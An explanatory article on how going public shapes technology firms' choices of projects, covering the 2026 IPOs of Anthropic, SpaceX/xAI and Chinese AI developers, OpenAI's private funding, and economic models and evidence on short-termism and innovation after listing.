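# How a stock-market listing changes the strategy of technology companies, from Uber to the frontier AI labs

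## What a listing changes, and which AI companies have listed

A company lists when it first sells shares to the general public and those shares begin trading on a stock exchange. The sale is called an initial public offering, or IPO. The company previously belonged to its founders, staff and a small group of investors, but after the IPO anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares. The company raises a large sum of money, but it must also publish regular reports, its share price moves throughout the trading day, and it gains shareholders its managers did not choose. People in finance and Silicon Valley have argued for decades about whether these changes lead technology companies to drop ambitious projects or compromise their original mission.

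The argument became pressing in 2026 because of which companies might list. In June, Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* counted three American companies that could list within the year at a value above $1 trillion, which no company had ever done on a US exchange. They were SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had recently bought his AI company xAI; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. All three train models near the limit of what AI can currently do, and such companies are known as frontier labs. Anthropic and OpenAI also say that they exist to make advanced AI go well for humanity, and both have warned that it could go very badly. Their listings would therefore raise a question that Facebook's did not, which is whether a company with public shareholders would hold back a model it thought dangerous if that meant losing a quarter's growth.

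### From the filing to the first trade

To list in the United States, a company first files a prospectus on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator. The prospectus must describe the company's business, its accounts, the risks it faces and who controls it. The company may file confidentially at first, so that SEC staff can ask for changes before rivals and reporters read it, but it must publish the prospectus before it starts selling shares. Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June 2026. A week later OpenAI announced that it had done the same, saying it expected the news to leak anyway, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Publication is often outsiders' first chance to see how much a famous start-up loses and how little say they would have as shareholders. Three days before Anthropic's shares began to trade, Euronews'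 *Five things you need to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) pointed to paper losses in the tens of billions and to an arrangement that leaves shareholders with little influence.

The company then prices its shares. It hires banks as underwriters, which buy the new shares and resell them to investors. Managers and bankers spend about a week on a roadshow, presenting the company to large funds and collecting orders at a provisional price. Anthropic opened its roadshow on 10 November with 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64.4 billion (Anthropic, 2026). On 18 November it set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

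The banks also get an option to buy extra shares. Anthropic's banks had 30 days to buy up to 147 million, or 15% of the offering. The Standard, in *SpaceX IPO raises US$85.7 billion as underwriters exercise greenshoe option*, compares this kind of option to a safety valve. The banks sell the extra shares to investors before they own them. If the price then falls, they buy the shares they owe on the open market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy them from the company at the offer price, which raises more cash for the company. Anthropic's price rose, and the banks bought all 147 million.

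The most obvious benefit of a listing is cash. A company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, and a public share price makes the next sale easier. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, raised about HK$4.8 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It later raised more than three times as much by selling new shares and bonds that holders can convert into shares. Davis Polk, the law firm on that deal, describes it in *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds*.

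The company can also set the price too low. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At that close, the 980 million shares were worth about $13.9 billion more than buyers had paid, and Anthropic might in principle have raised nearly all of that by charging more. Companies normally set the price low enough for early buyers to profit, though rarely by this much.

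### After the first day

After listing, a company's share price changes throughout the trading day, often for reasons that have little to do with its managers' decisions. Anthropic's first close came on a day when the Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on that exchange, fell 2.3%. Managers still can't ignore the price, because they pay staff partly in shares. Companies usually make insiders wait some months before selling freely, to avoid flooding the market, but Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day. Once they can sell, staff whose wealth has been tied up in shares for years can buy a house or leave the company. Those who stay, and anyone the company wants to hire, can check each day what the share portion of their pay is worth.

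Under current US rules, a listed company also files a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters and a full-year report, Form 10-K, after the fourth, according to Mondaq. The SEC has required quarterly filings since 1970, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC proposes semiannual reporting option for public companies*. On 5 May 2026 it proposed letting companies choose each year to file a single half-year report in place of the three quarterly ones. In mid-October, *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?* (Ouseph, 2026) described finance teams still waiting for the SEC to finish its rules. Critics blame quarterly reports for short-termism, meaning that managers give up long-run value to improve the results or the share price now. Comparing companies that switched with those that stayed quarterly would give researchers a new test of this, but a weak one,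 because companies would choose for themselves and the two groups would probably differ in other ways.

Analysts at banks and brokers read the reports and publish forecasts of the company's earnings, along with a target for its share price. The broker Needham began covering Anthropic on the first day of trading with a recommendation to buy and a target of $150, as Dina also reported. The target is 81% above the offer price. Investors can then compare the company's results with the forecasts, and its shares can drop if it earns less than analysts expected, even if it earns a lot.

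Anthropic's listing brings in several kinds of shareholder. The company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for individual investors, Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Index funds, which buy every company in a given index, will bring in people who never chose Anthropic, many of them through retirement plans, as Revell (2026) explained in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. Activist investors take a stake in a company and press its managers to sell a division, cut spending or accept new directors, and they can try to win over enough other shareholders to force the change. Smaller shareholders have had a milder option, the right to put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. In September, Beyoud (2026) reported in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* that the SEC wants to scrap the rules behind that right.

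Under US law, shareholders can also sue for damages over a materially false or misleading statement in a prospectus, generally without having to prove that the company lied on purpose. For later statements, they have to show intent or recklessness. They usually sue after the share price falls, because they can only claim for a loss. An AI developer's lawyers will therefore want vague wording about its future plans, but a company that has described in its prospectus how dangerous its models could become will find it harder to play down the danger later.

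### Raising money in private instead

Almost none of this applies to a private company. In a private round, it sells shares or notes to selected investors, who then have no public market in which to sell them. A few large funds and companies see the accounts in confidence and negotiate the price and terms, which may include a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. The valuation then stands until the next round. A private round can raise as much as a listing. OpenAI's private round of March 2026 drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That is slightly more than Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised in total in November.

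A private company also has to satisfy investors, but there are fewer of them, most of the disagreement happens in private, and the pressure tends to come all at once, when the company negotiates a funding round. In September OpenAI valued itself at $1.5 trillion and investors offered $1.2 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). OpenAI later cut its goal for the round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

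### Narrowing, mission drift and pacing

People who worry about listings often treat several separate worries as one, but a company can easily do one of the things they fear without doing the others.

Narrowing means closing, selling or underfunding projects outside the business that earns most of the revenue. Uber listed in 2019 and at the end of 2020 agreed to sell its self-driving unit. Mission drift is a change in a company's stated purpose, or in how closely it follows that purpose. Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, listed in 2015 and two years later gave up its certification as a socially responsible business. Pacing means delaying the training or release of an AI model for safety reasons, at a commercial cost. In 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and got the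 public's attention.

Uber's sale is a poor guide to what a listed lab would do with a dangerous model. A lab might narrow its work by shutting its side products and putting all its computing power into its strongest models, which could well make it go faster. It might keep all its research projects and its founding statement unchanged and still release a model three months too early. Or it might rewrite the statement and keep funding the same work. Investors can see a sold division in the accounts, and anyone can compare two versions of a mission statement, but a delay that a lab considered and decided against usually leaves no public trace. Evidence on pacing will therefore probably stay thin, and it is tempting to fill the gap with what economists know about investment.

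None of these examples shows that listing was the cause. Uber sold its self-driving unit during a pandemic that had sharply reduced demand for rides. Anthropic held Claude back while it was private, which is weak evidence of whether it would do so with public shareholders.

Two common ways to soften the pressure are founder control and becoming a public benefit corporation. Under founder control, special shares give founders more votes than their share of ownership. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Musk held 82.4% of the votes through such shares after SpaceX's listing, so no activist could outvote him. This protects whatever the founder wants, which may not be the mission. A public benefit corporation is a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is one, and its stated purpose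 is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law leaves open which interest should win, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance them. According to Axios, the status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

### Where the AI developers stand in December 2026

Microsoft listed in 1986, Google in 2004 and Meta (then Facebook) in 2012, all long before AI became central to them. They pay for much of their AI work with profits from software, search and advertising, and nobody can buy shares in the AI work alone.

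The first companies to list as developers of large AI models did so in Hong Kong. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, began trading on 8 January 2026. It raised about HK$4.35 billion according to Linklaters (2026), one of its law firms, or US$558 million according to AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) reports HK$4.17 billion, perhaps after costs. MiniMax followed on 9 January, raising HK$4.8 billion (US$619 million), and its shares more than doubled that day. Zhipu earmarked 70% of the money it raised for research and development. MiniMax planned to spend its proceeds developing models and products over five years, according to Maples Group, one of its advisers. Readers can compare each company's later spending with these plans to look for signs that its strategy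 has narrowed.

By June, MiniMax's shares had risen more than fourfold and both companies were preparing second listings in mainland China, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Their rival Moonshot stayed private. Caixin Global reported that its founder, Yang Zhilin, considered private markets more efficient for AI start-ups at that point and had recently raised more than $500 million privately.

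SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, as Bloomberg noted in *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026), so investors who wanted the AI company had to take the rockets and the satellite internet with it. SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135, for $75 billion, and began trading on 12 June. After the banks had used their option the total came to 638,888,888 shares and about $85.7 billion, by the figures in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). (Shares times price gives $86.25 billion, and SpaceX did not explain the gap.)

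Anthropic took the record from SpaceX five months later. In May it had raised $65 billion privately at a valuation of $965 billion. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Anthropic (2026) published the final figures the next day. The company and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 for $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic. Alongside the listing, Anthropic sold another 313 million shares at the same price in a private placement. This raised $26.0 billion from seven companies that make chips or run data centres: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The two sales raised $119.5 billion in total, of which about $117.6 billion went to Anthropic before fees. Some reports, for instance CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, give a lower figure of $81.3 billion, which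 leaves out both the banks' extra shares and the private placement.

OpenAI is still private. It was valued at $852 billion in June, when it announced its IPO filing and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that OpenAI would not rush to list (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 6 November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). On 1 December the funding round was still open, and EconoTimes put the listing in the first half of 2027.

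## Economic models of why listing might change which projects a firm chooses

OpenAI's remark about its plans being easier to carry out in private resembles an old complaint among managers, that the stock market makes companies think short-term. Since the late 1980s, economists have built several models in which managers pass up good projects even though investors are fully rational. Many economists had previously dismissed the complaint, reasoning that a project that adds value ought to raise the share price, so managers who care about the share price ought to take it on. Other models describe managers who waste money until the stock market stops them.

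### Two views of public money

Bernstein (2011), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, called the two main positions the "financing" view and the "incentives" view.

On the financing view, a listing lets a firm take more risk because it can fund research by selling shares instead of borrowing. Loans suit research badly because a lender earns the same interest whether an invention sells modestly or makes billions, and has little to seize and sell if the research fails. Shareholders share in the profits if it succeeds. They can also own small stakes in hundreds of companies, so one failure costs each of them very little, whereas a founder with everything in one company might reasonably want to play safe.

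On the incentives view, inventors own a smaller share of what they invent after a listing, and they have less reason to stay once they can sell their shares. Managers worry about takeovers and their own jobs, so they lean towards projects they can easily explain to investors who see little beyond the results. Bernstein's findings mostly favour this view, but incentives and new cash can work together, since managers of a newly listed firm may spend its cash on technology that someone else has already made work.

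Investors who hold shares for only a few months are often blamed for short-termism, but they can't fully explain it, as Froot, Perold and Stein (1991) showed in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*. If a company announces a good ten-year investment and the share price rises that day, a trader who sells the next morning has already made money from it. Short-termism arises only if something stops the price from reflecting the investment. Jeremy Stein had identified one such obstacle in 1989.

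### Stein's model: inflating earnings that nobody believes

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, modeled a company whose annual earnings have a lasting part, which drifts up or down over time, and a part that is luck. Nobody can see the two parts separately, so investors use this year's earnings to forecast all later earnings.

Managers can add to this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, without investors seeing it. They might cut the time that staff spend with clients, or charge higher prices and lose customers later. The first borrowed dollar costs 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the return investors require, and each further dollar costs more because managers give up the least valuable investments first. The company is therefore worth most when its managers borrow nothing.

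Each year the managers sell a fraction π of their shares at the market price and keep the rest. Stein had them maximise

this year's earnings + π × share price + (1 − π) × next year's earnings ÷ (1 + r).

Suppose they borrow one more dollar. This year's earnings rise by a dollar. Investors take it for genuine earnings and raise their forecast for every later year by some fraction of a dollar, call it s, which adds s/r to the share price. The managers collect a share π of that. Next year earnings fall by c′(b), the cost of the last dollar borrowed, but the managers feel this only on the shares they kept. They stop borrowing when the gain equals the cost:

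1 + πs/r = (1 − π) × c′(b) ÷ (1 + r).

If π is zero, c′(b) equals 1 + r and the managers borrow nothing. With r at 10%, s at one half and managers who sell a tenth of their shares, c′(b) is about 1.83, so the managers would turn down a hidden investment that returned 80% in a year. This figure is extreme, partly because investors in this model project every extra dollar of earnings indefinitely into the future.

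In Stein's model, investors know how much a manager in this position will inflate current earnings at the expense of later ones, and they subtract that amount before valuing the company, so the share price is right on average. Managers inflate earnings anyway, because if one of them stopped, investors would still subtract the usual amount and undervalue the company. Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. Managers and shareholders would all be better off if nobody inflated earnings and nobody expected it, but as soon as investors trusted the figures, managers would have a reason to inflate them.

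π also reflects the chance of a takeover that forces managers to sell their shares, or a company's need to issue new ones. A company with plenty of cash has a low π. By this reasoning, a private company that has to raise money every year faces this pressure too, although its investors can inspect the accounts and are harder to impress with one good year.

The other quantity, s, is high when this year's earnings predict later ones well. For a start-up whose future depends on a product that doesn't exist yet, s is close to zero, and the required return in the example above falls from 83% to 22%. Stein repeated a joke among analysts of young technology companies, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." A frontier lab with large losses may therefore face less of this pressure in its first years as a listed company than once it makes steady profits.

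Stein also described a case where managers seem to have avoided the problem by moving research outside the company. In 1980 Analog Devices, a listed chipmaker, set up a subsidiary to invest in small technology firms, whose losses did not count against its own earnings. A change in accounting rules in 1985 brought those losses into its accounts. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's in-house research budget kept growing. The timing is consistent with managers trying to protect reported earnings, but one company is weak evidence.

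The model fits large technology projects less well because it depends on investors not seeing the investment, and a self-driving unit or a billion-dollar training run is hard to hide. It explains the quiet neglect of a project better than its public closure. Stein answered that managers may also cut visible investment if they know more than investors do about how good their company is, because strong results now can prove its quality.

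### Why private owners can live with failure

Ferreira, Manso and Silva (2012), in *Incentives to Innovate and the Decision to Go Public or Private*, model a company that chooses between a conventional project and an innovative one. The company in the model runs for two years. The founder or whoever else controls it picks a project, sees how the first year goes, and may then switch. Outsiders can't tell which project was picked.

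In a simple example, a successful year earns 100 and a failed year earns nothing. The conventional project succeeds half the time, so its expected value over two years is 100. The innovative project has only a 40% chance of success in the first year, but if it works, that shows the idea is good, and the chance in the second year rises to 90%. If it fails, the founder goes back to the conventional project. The expected value of trying the innovative project is therefore 0.4 × (100 + 90) + 0.6 × 50, or 106. The company should innovate, even though it will probably have a bad first year.

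If the company is private, outsiders don't see the first year's result. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the founder needs cash after that year and has to sell. After a failure the company is worth 50. A buyer can't tell whether the founder is selling because of a failure or a need for cash, and so pays about 59. A founder who doesn't need cash will therefore sell after a failure and hold on after a success. The buyer could be the public, so the sale may itself be a listing. Ferreira and colleagues called this tolerance for failure. The founder can sell a failed company for more than it is worth, and this option is worth more with the innovative project because that project fails more often. Guttman and Meng (2021), in *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, found something similar in a model where managers can withhold bad news, an option that is worth more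 when the project is riskier.

If the company is listed, everyone sees the first year's result. After a failure the shares are worth 50. After a success investors still don't know which project produced it, and the company is worth 150 if the project was conventional and 190 if it was innovative. Suppose investors believed that the founder always innovated and paid 190 after any success. A founder who secretly chose the conventional project would get 190 half the time and 50 the other half. That averages 120, compared with 106 from innovating, so investors couldn't keep believing that the founder always innovates. In equilibrium the founder innovates about 80% of the time. If the chance of needing cash rises to three in ten, that drops to about 26%, because more founders sell for innocent reasons and a founder selling overpriced shares is less likely to be noticed.

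The private company can also choose the wrong project. If the innovative project's chance of success in the first year is 35% instead of 40%, it is worth 99, slightly less than the conventional one. The listed company now always chooses correctly, but the private founder still innovates because the option to exit makes up the difference. Ferreira and colleagues called this inefficient long-termism.

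The same model can include the financing view. In the example with the 40% chance, listing costs the company about 1.2 in expected value, because the founder plays safe in 20% of cases and the company loses 6 each time. If raising the money from public investors saves the company more than 1.2, the founder should still list.

The assumption about secrecy fits a family firm that discloses little better than it fits OpenAI, whose funding talks the press often reports. In this model, a private company behaves more like a listed one when outsiders can follow it more closely.

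### A worked example

Whether listing changes which projects a firm chooses depends in large part on how much its managers care about today's share price and how far that price is from the firm's true value. For example, a firm might choose between two projects. The core project is worth 110, and investors price it at 110. The ambitious project is worth 160 in expectation, but investors price it at 70 while it is running.

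The price of 70 may be reasonable. Investors who see heavy losses might think there is a one in four chance that the firm has a project worth 160 and a three in four chance that it is a failing business worth 40, for an expected value of 70.

The managers put a weight of *a* on today's price and 1 − *a* on true value. The core project is worth 110 to them whatever *a* is. The ambitious one is worth 70*a* + 160(1 − *a*), or 160 − 90*a*. They choose the core project when 160 − 90*a* is less than 110, meaning *a* is above 5/9, or about 0.56. If they do, shareholders who would have kept their shares to the end lose 50.

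There are several ways to save the ambitious project:

| Situation | Weight on price (a) | Price of ambitious project | Its worth to managers | Their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.6 | 70 | 106 | Core |
| Founder control | 0.3 | 70 | 133 | Ambitious |
| Longer vesting | 0.5 | 70 | 115 | Ambitious |
| Better disclosure | 0.6 | 100 | 124 | Ambitious |

Founder control lowers a because shareholders can't remove the founder over a bad year. Chemmanur and Jiao (2006), in *Dual Class IPOs, Share Recapitalizations, and Unifications*, modelled a founder whose long-term project looks unpromising at first, so that outside shareholders may vote for a rival who wants to take over. Shares with extra votes remove that danger, but they also protect lazy or untalented founders, and investors can't easily tell which kind they have. In the model, extra votes are worth having when the founder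 has a strong reputation and the long-term project is much more valuable than the short-term one. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that about 35% of the companies that listed in the US in 2025 gave some shares more votes than others, compared with about 10% in 2000. But they found no evidence that chief executives of such firms stay in office longer, which casts doubt on the idea that extra votes protect their jobs. Even with extra votes, a founder who plans to sell shares soon, or whose company has to raise more money, will care about the share price.

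Managers can sell shares they received as pay only once the shares vest, so later vesting means that fewer of their shares depend on this year's price. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, tested whether this affects investment by counting the shares and options due to vest for each chief executive in each quarter. Boards had mostly set those dates years before, so they were unlikely to reflect the firm's current prospects. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting went with a fall in the growth of investment equal to 0.2% of the firm's assets a year, or 11% of the average investment rate. This is decent evidence that managers' exposure to the current share price matters, though the effect is far smaller than the one in Stein's formula. Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, noted that a firm might still sensibly let managers sell early, even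 though it distorts their choices, because staff need money to live on.

Disclosure affects the price instead. If the firm can persuade investors that the chance of a good project is one in two, the price rises to 100 and the threshold for a rises from 5/9 to 5/6. This helps only if the firm discloses something that separates a good project from a failing business, such as test results. More detail about this quarter's losses could make things worse. Tighter accounting rules can also have bad effects. In *Information versus Investment*, Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina estimated a model in which managers can either misreport earnings or change real investment to reach the numbers they want. When regulators eliminate misreporting, managers distort investment instead. Even so, the best level of regulation in the model is higher than the level they estimated from the data.

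The share price can also push managers towards expansion. Aghion and Stein modelled a manager who divides effort between sales growth and profit margins, while investors pay most attention to whichever they think the firm is pursuing. Suppose a growth plan is worth 100 and priced at 100. Returning to the core business would be worth 110, but investors would at first price the firm at 90 because its sales would disappoint them. A manager who puts more than half the weight on the current share price, and the rest on long-run value, stays with growth. As the market fills up, growth becomes such a poor choice that the firm has to give it up. Investors' enthusiasm for growth therefore delays the return to the core business and makes it more abrupt. Aghion and Stein's example was Amazon, which spent four years on growth and then almost two years cutting costs.

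These calculations include only value to shareholders. Most of the benefit from delaying a dangerous AI model would go to people who own no shares in the lab, so even a manager with *a* = 0 might release it. Founder control or longer vesting could save an ambitious research programme without making the lab any more likely to delay a dangerous model. Delay would require managers who care about people outside the company, or somebody with the power to make them act as if they did.

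### When narrowing is the right decision

Suppose now that the ambitious project is a bad one, worth 90 against the core project's 110, but that the founder enjoys running it enough to value it at another 30 personally. Investors can't distinguish it from the good project or from a failing business, so they price it at 70 as well. Its value to the founder is 70a + 90(1 − a) + 30, or 120 − 20a. The founder keeps the project if a is 0.3, which leaves shareholders 20 worse off, but drops it if a is 0.6.

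Founder control protects both the project worth 160 and the one worth 90 from market pressure that would otherwise end them. If all ambitious projects were one of these two kinds, protecting founders would benefit shareholders as long as more than two in seven were worth 160. Outsiders who see a company close a research unit usually can't tell which kind it was.

The economist Michael Jensen argued in the 1980s that managers with spare cash and little supervision tend to spend it badly, and that their complaints about market pressure are self-serving. Stein accepted that this happens, but objected that the argument relies on the market cutting only bad projects, which investors with incomplete information are unlikely to do. In the model by Ferreira and colleagues, inefficient long-termism can lead to the same waste even if nobody is vain.

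Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, model both the benefits and the harms of founder control. Founders work harder when they know shareholders can't remove them afterwards. But the longer they are in charge, the more they take for themselves, which can include running loss-making projects they like. Data on US firms from 1971 to 2022 fit this fairly well. After firms adopted unequal votes, their market value rose relative to their assets, but the gain had essentially disappeared ten years later. Their patent output rose and stayed higher. Among firms with slow-growing sales, older ones with unequal votes adjusted their investment less to their opportunities, as you would expect if founders were holding on to projects they liked. So market pressure is probably more useful in an old company than in a young one.

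The chief executives who cut investment when their shares vested are harder to judge. Edmans and colleagues considered whether these executives were simply cutting waste. If so, one might expect their firms to become more efficient elsewhere too, but neither costs relative to sales nor sales growth improved. Edmans and colleagues acknowledged that this test is indirect, because they could see how much a firm invested but not whether the investment was any good.

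### What the models predict

If the financing view is right, listing should matter most for firms that are short of cash. After listing, they should spend more on research and may buy more technology from others. A firm that already had rich private backers should hardly change.

The model by Ferreira and colleagues implies that firms choose more novel projects after going private and more conventional ones after listing. This is hard to test because owners in the model list when conventional work has become the better option, for example after a breakthrough that they now want to sell. Such a firm would have moved to more conventional research even if it had stayed private. To avoid this selection effect, researchers need to study firms for which listing or staying private was decided by chance.

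Stein's model implies that managers will cut investment where investors can't see it, such as in customer service or pricing. The cuts should be largest when managers are about to sell shares or the company is about to issue some, and in mature firms whose share price reacts strongly to earnings. Listed firms whose share price barely reacts to earnings should invest much as private firms do. Ordinary accounting data will miss many of these cuts, because managers are least likely to cut the spending that is easiest to measure. Share prices are also a poor test of the model. They tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which Jensen took as a sign that investors reward long-term thinking. But Stein pointed out that short-sighted managers approve only exceptionally good projects, so investors should be especially pleased when they announce one.

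If a firm that narrows its range of projects is mostly cutting waste, the business it keeps should do better afterwards, and the projects it drops should do badly under new owners. A buyer's success with one of them would be evidence against this explanation, though a single success with a risky project could easily be luck.

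## Firms that listed compared with firms that withdrew

Firms tend to list when they are doing unusually well. A drug company with a good trial result can get a high price for its shares and has an obvious use for the money. Its next few discoveries will probably be less impressive than the one that brought it to market, even if it had stayed private. Someone who compares its research before and after the listing will see a decline and may blame the shareholders. This selection effect makes the economic models hard to test, because the difference comes from which firms list and when.

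In the three years before listing, the firms Bernstein studied held patents that later patents cited 89% more often than the average for the same year and technology. Three years after the listing, the citation rate of their new patents had dropped by nearly a third. But the drop began two years before the listing, when these firms had no public shareholders to please.

A fairer way to compare listed and private firms is to look at firms that were all about to list, some of which withdrew for reasons unrelated to their research. Comparing listed firms with private firms in general doesn't help much, because most private firms never come close to listing and do different kinds of work.

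### Letting the Nasdaq decide

Bernstein found something close to this among firms that filed to list and then withdrew, in a paper published in the Journal of Finance in 2015. In the US filings he collected from 1985 to 2003, 5,583 firms went through with their listing and 1,599 withdrew. He kept only firms that had patented something in the years around the filing, which left 1,488 listed firms and 323 withdrawn ones, with about 44,000 patents in total. Before the filing, the two groups were similar in size, age, profitability, research spending and how often other inventors cited their patents, though the firms that withdrew had somewhat more cash for their size.

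Some firms withdraw because investors examined them and disliked what they found, so the two groups may differ for reasons other than the listing. Bernstein therefore used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each firm filed. If share prices fall while a firm is marketing its shares, investors offer less and some owners decide to stay private. On average, the index rose 3% in those two months for firms that completed their listing and fell 6% for firms that withdrew. A firm can't simply wait for a better month, because its registration lapses 270 days after the last amendment and it can't raise money privately while the filing is pending.

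The first stage of the calculation measures how much movements in the Nasdaq affected a firm's chance of listing. The coefficient in the 2011 draft is 0.704, which means that a 10% fall in the index made a firm about 7 percentage points less likely to list. The F-statistic, which measures whether this link is strong enough to use in the rest of the calculation, is 47.79, and economists usually want at least 10.

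Bernstein explains the next step with three types of firm, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose that, if they stayed private, firms with excellent prospects would produce research of quality 3, middling firms 2 and poor firms 1. Excellent firms list whatever the market does, middling firms list only if the market rises, and poor firms always withdraw. Suppose also that listing lowers the quality of any firm's research by 1.

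| Firm's prospects | Market rises | Market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Lists, quality 2 | Lists, quality 2 |
| Middling | Lists, quality 1 | Withdraws, quality 2 |
| Poor | Withdraws, quality 1 | Withdraws, quality 1 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.67 |

With equal numbers in each box, firms that listed average 1.67 and firms that withdrew average 1.33, so listing looks good for research even though it harmed every firm that listed. Comparing the two market columns avoids this mistake because each contains the same mix of firms. Firms that met a rising market did worse by 0.33. Only a third of the firms changed their decision because of the market, so the whole difference must come from them. Dividing 0.33 by one third gives the true effect of listing, a loss of 1.

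The real data showed roughly this pattern. A plain comparison of listed and withdrawn firms found almost no difference in how often others cited their later patents, but a large difference appeared when Bernstein used the index.

### A fall in citations but not in patents

Bernstein measured a patent's quality by counting how often later patents cited it in the year of its approval and the three years after, then dividing by the average for patents of the same year and technology. In the published article, listing cut this measure by 40% over the next five years. The draft's abstract gave about 50%, although one of the draft's main estimates came to 43.5%. Bernstein found no change in the number of patents in either version.

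Technology companies kept patenting at the same rate after they went public, but fewer people built on their inventions. A summary for Stanford's business school (Andrews, 2013) is therefore misleading when it says that innovation "slowed down by about 40%". Their patents had started with almost twice the citations of an average patent, so a 40% fall would leave them slightly above average.

Bernstein found that each listed firm's most-cited patent got worse by about as much as its average patent, and the number of patents did not rise. This suggests that the average did not fall merely because listed firms began patenting ideas they would once have thought too minor. The gap between listed and withdrawn firms appeared only from the second year after the IPO filing, which fits the time research takes.

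The draft comes close to directly testing whether firms narrow their focus, at least in research. After listing, firms' patents covered a smaller range of technologies. Patent quality fell by about 49% in technologies where the firm had already been strong, with no clear difference in others. So these firms seem to have concentrated on their main fields while doing less original work there. Someone looking only at the amount of research in the main business would have missed this decline.

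### Could the market change research in some other way?

All this depends on the unprovable assumption that two months of Nasdaq movements affect a firm's research over the next five years only by changing whether it lists. Even a small violation would matter because the index changes so few decisions. By the draft's figures, a 10% fall in the Nasdaq keeps about 7 firms in 100 private, and each of them gains 0.83 on a citation measure that averaged 1.91 before filing. Averaged over all 100 firms, that is a gain of about 3%. If the same fall raised that measure by 3% in some other way, the estimated effect of listing would be entirely spurious.

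A fall in the Nasdaq might mean that a technology has worse prospects, which could affect a firm's innovation whether or not it lists. Bernstein's measure largely deals with this because it compares each patent with others in the same technology. The index also did not predict trends in the fields where the firms had been working. Firms that file just before a market fall might differ from other firms, but those that met a sharp fall had similar finances and earlier patents to others that filed in the same year. Weak differences in profitability and venture capital backing appeared only when he split the firms at the median.

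He also ran a placebo test. If the market affected research directly, its movements after a firm had listed or withdrawn should matter too, and they didn't. This is good evidence, but I don't think it is conclusive, because a market fall probably matters more to a firm that is raising money than to one that has finished.

A remaining problem is that the calculation treats all listed firms alike, although those that list in a falling market get a lower price and raise less cash. If having plenty of cash in itself leads firms towards selling what they already have, part of the 40% comes from the amount raised.

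The dot-com crash could also bias the estimate, because almost a third of the withdrawals happened in 2000. When Bernstein left out every firm that filed in 1999 or 2000, the estimate became less precise but remained statistically significant.

Not all the withdrawn firms stayed private. Within five years, 18% had listed at a second attempt and other companies had bought 29%, compared with 24% of the firms that listed. *A success dressed as a failure?* (Helbing and Lucey, 2024) covers 334 European firms that withdrew between 2001 and 2015. Most of them ended up in a merger or acquisition, usually soon afterwards, and few filed again. Bernstein's 40% is therefore a comparison of listing with failing to list at that moment, not with staying private and independent for a long time. It probably understates the effect of listing, because some of the comparison firms went public later.

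### The people who left and the companies they bought

Bernstein could follow individual inventors because patents carry their names. Inventors at firms that listed were 18% more likely to leave than inventors at firms that withdrew, and those who stayed at listed firms produced patents with 48% fewer citations than before. At firms that listed, the inventors who left had produced better patents before the listing than those who stayed, while the reverse was true at firms that withdrew. The gap in departures was larger, at 27.5%, among inventors who first patented elsewhere three or more years after the filing. A two-month market dip should have long stopped mattering by then, so the gap probably doesn't just reflect a falling market making it harder for inventors at withdrawn firms to find another job.

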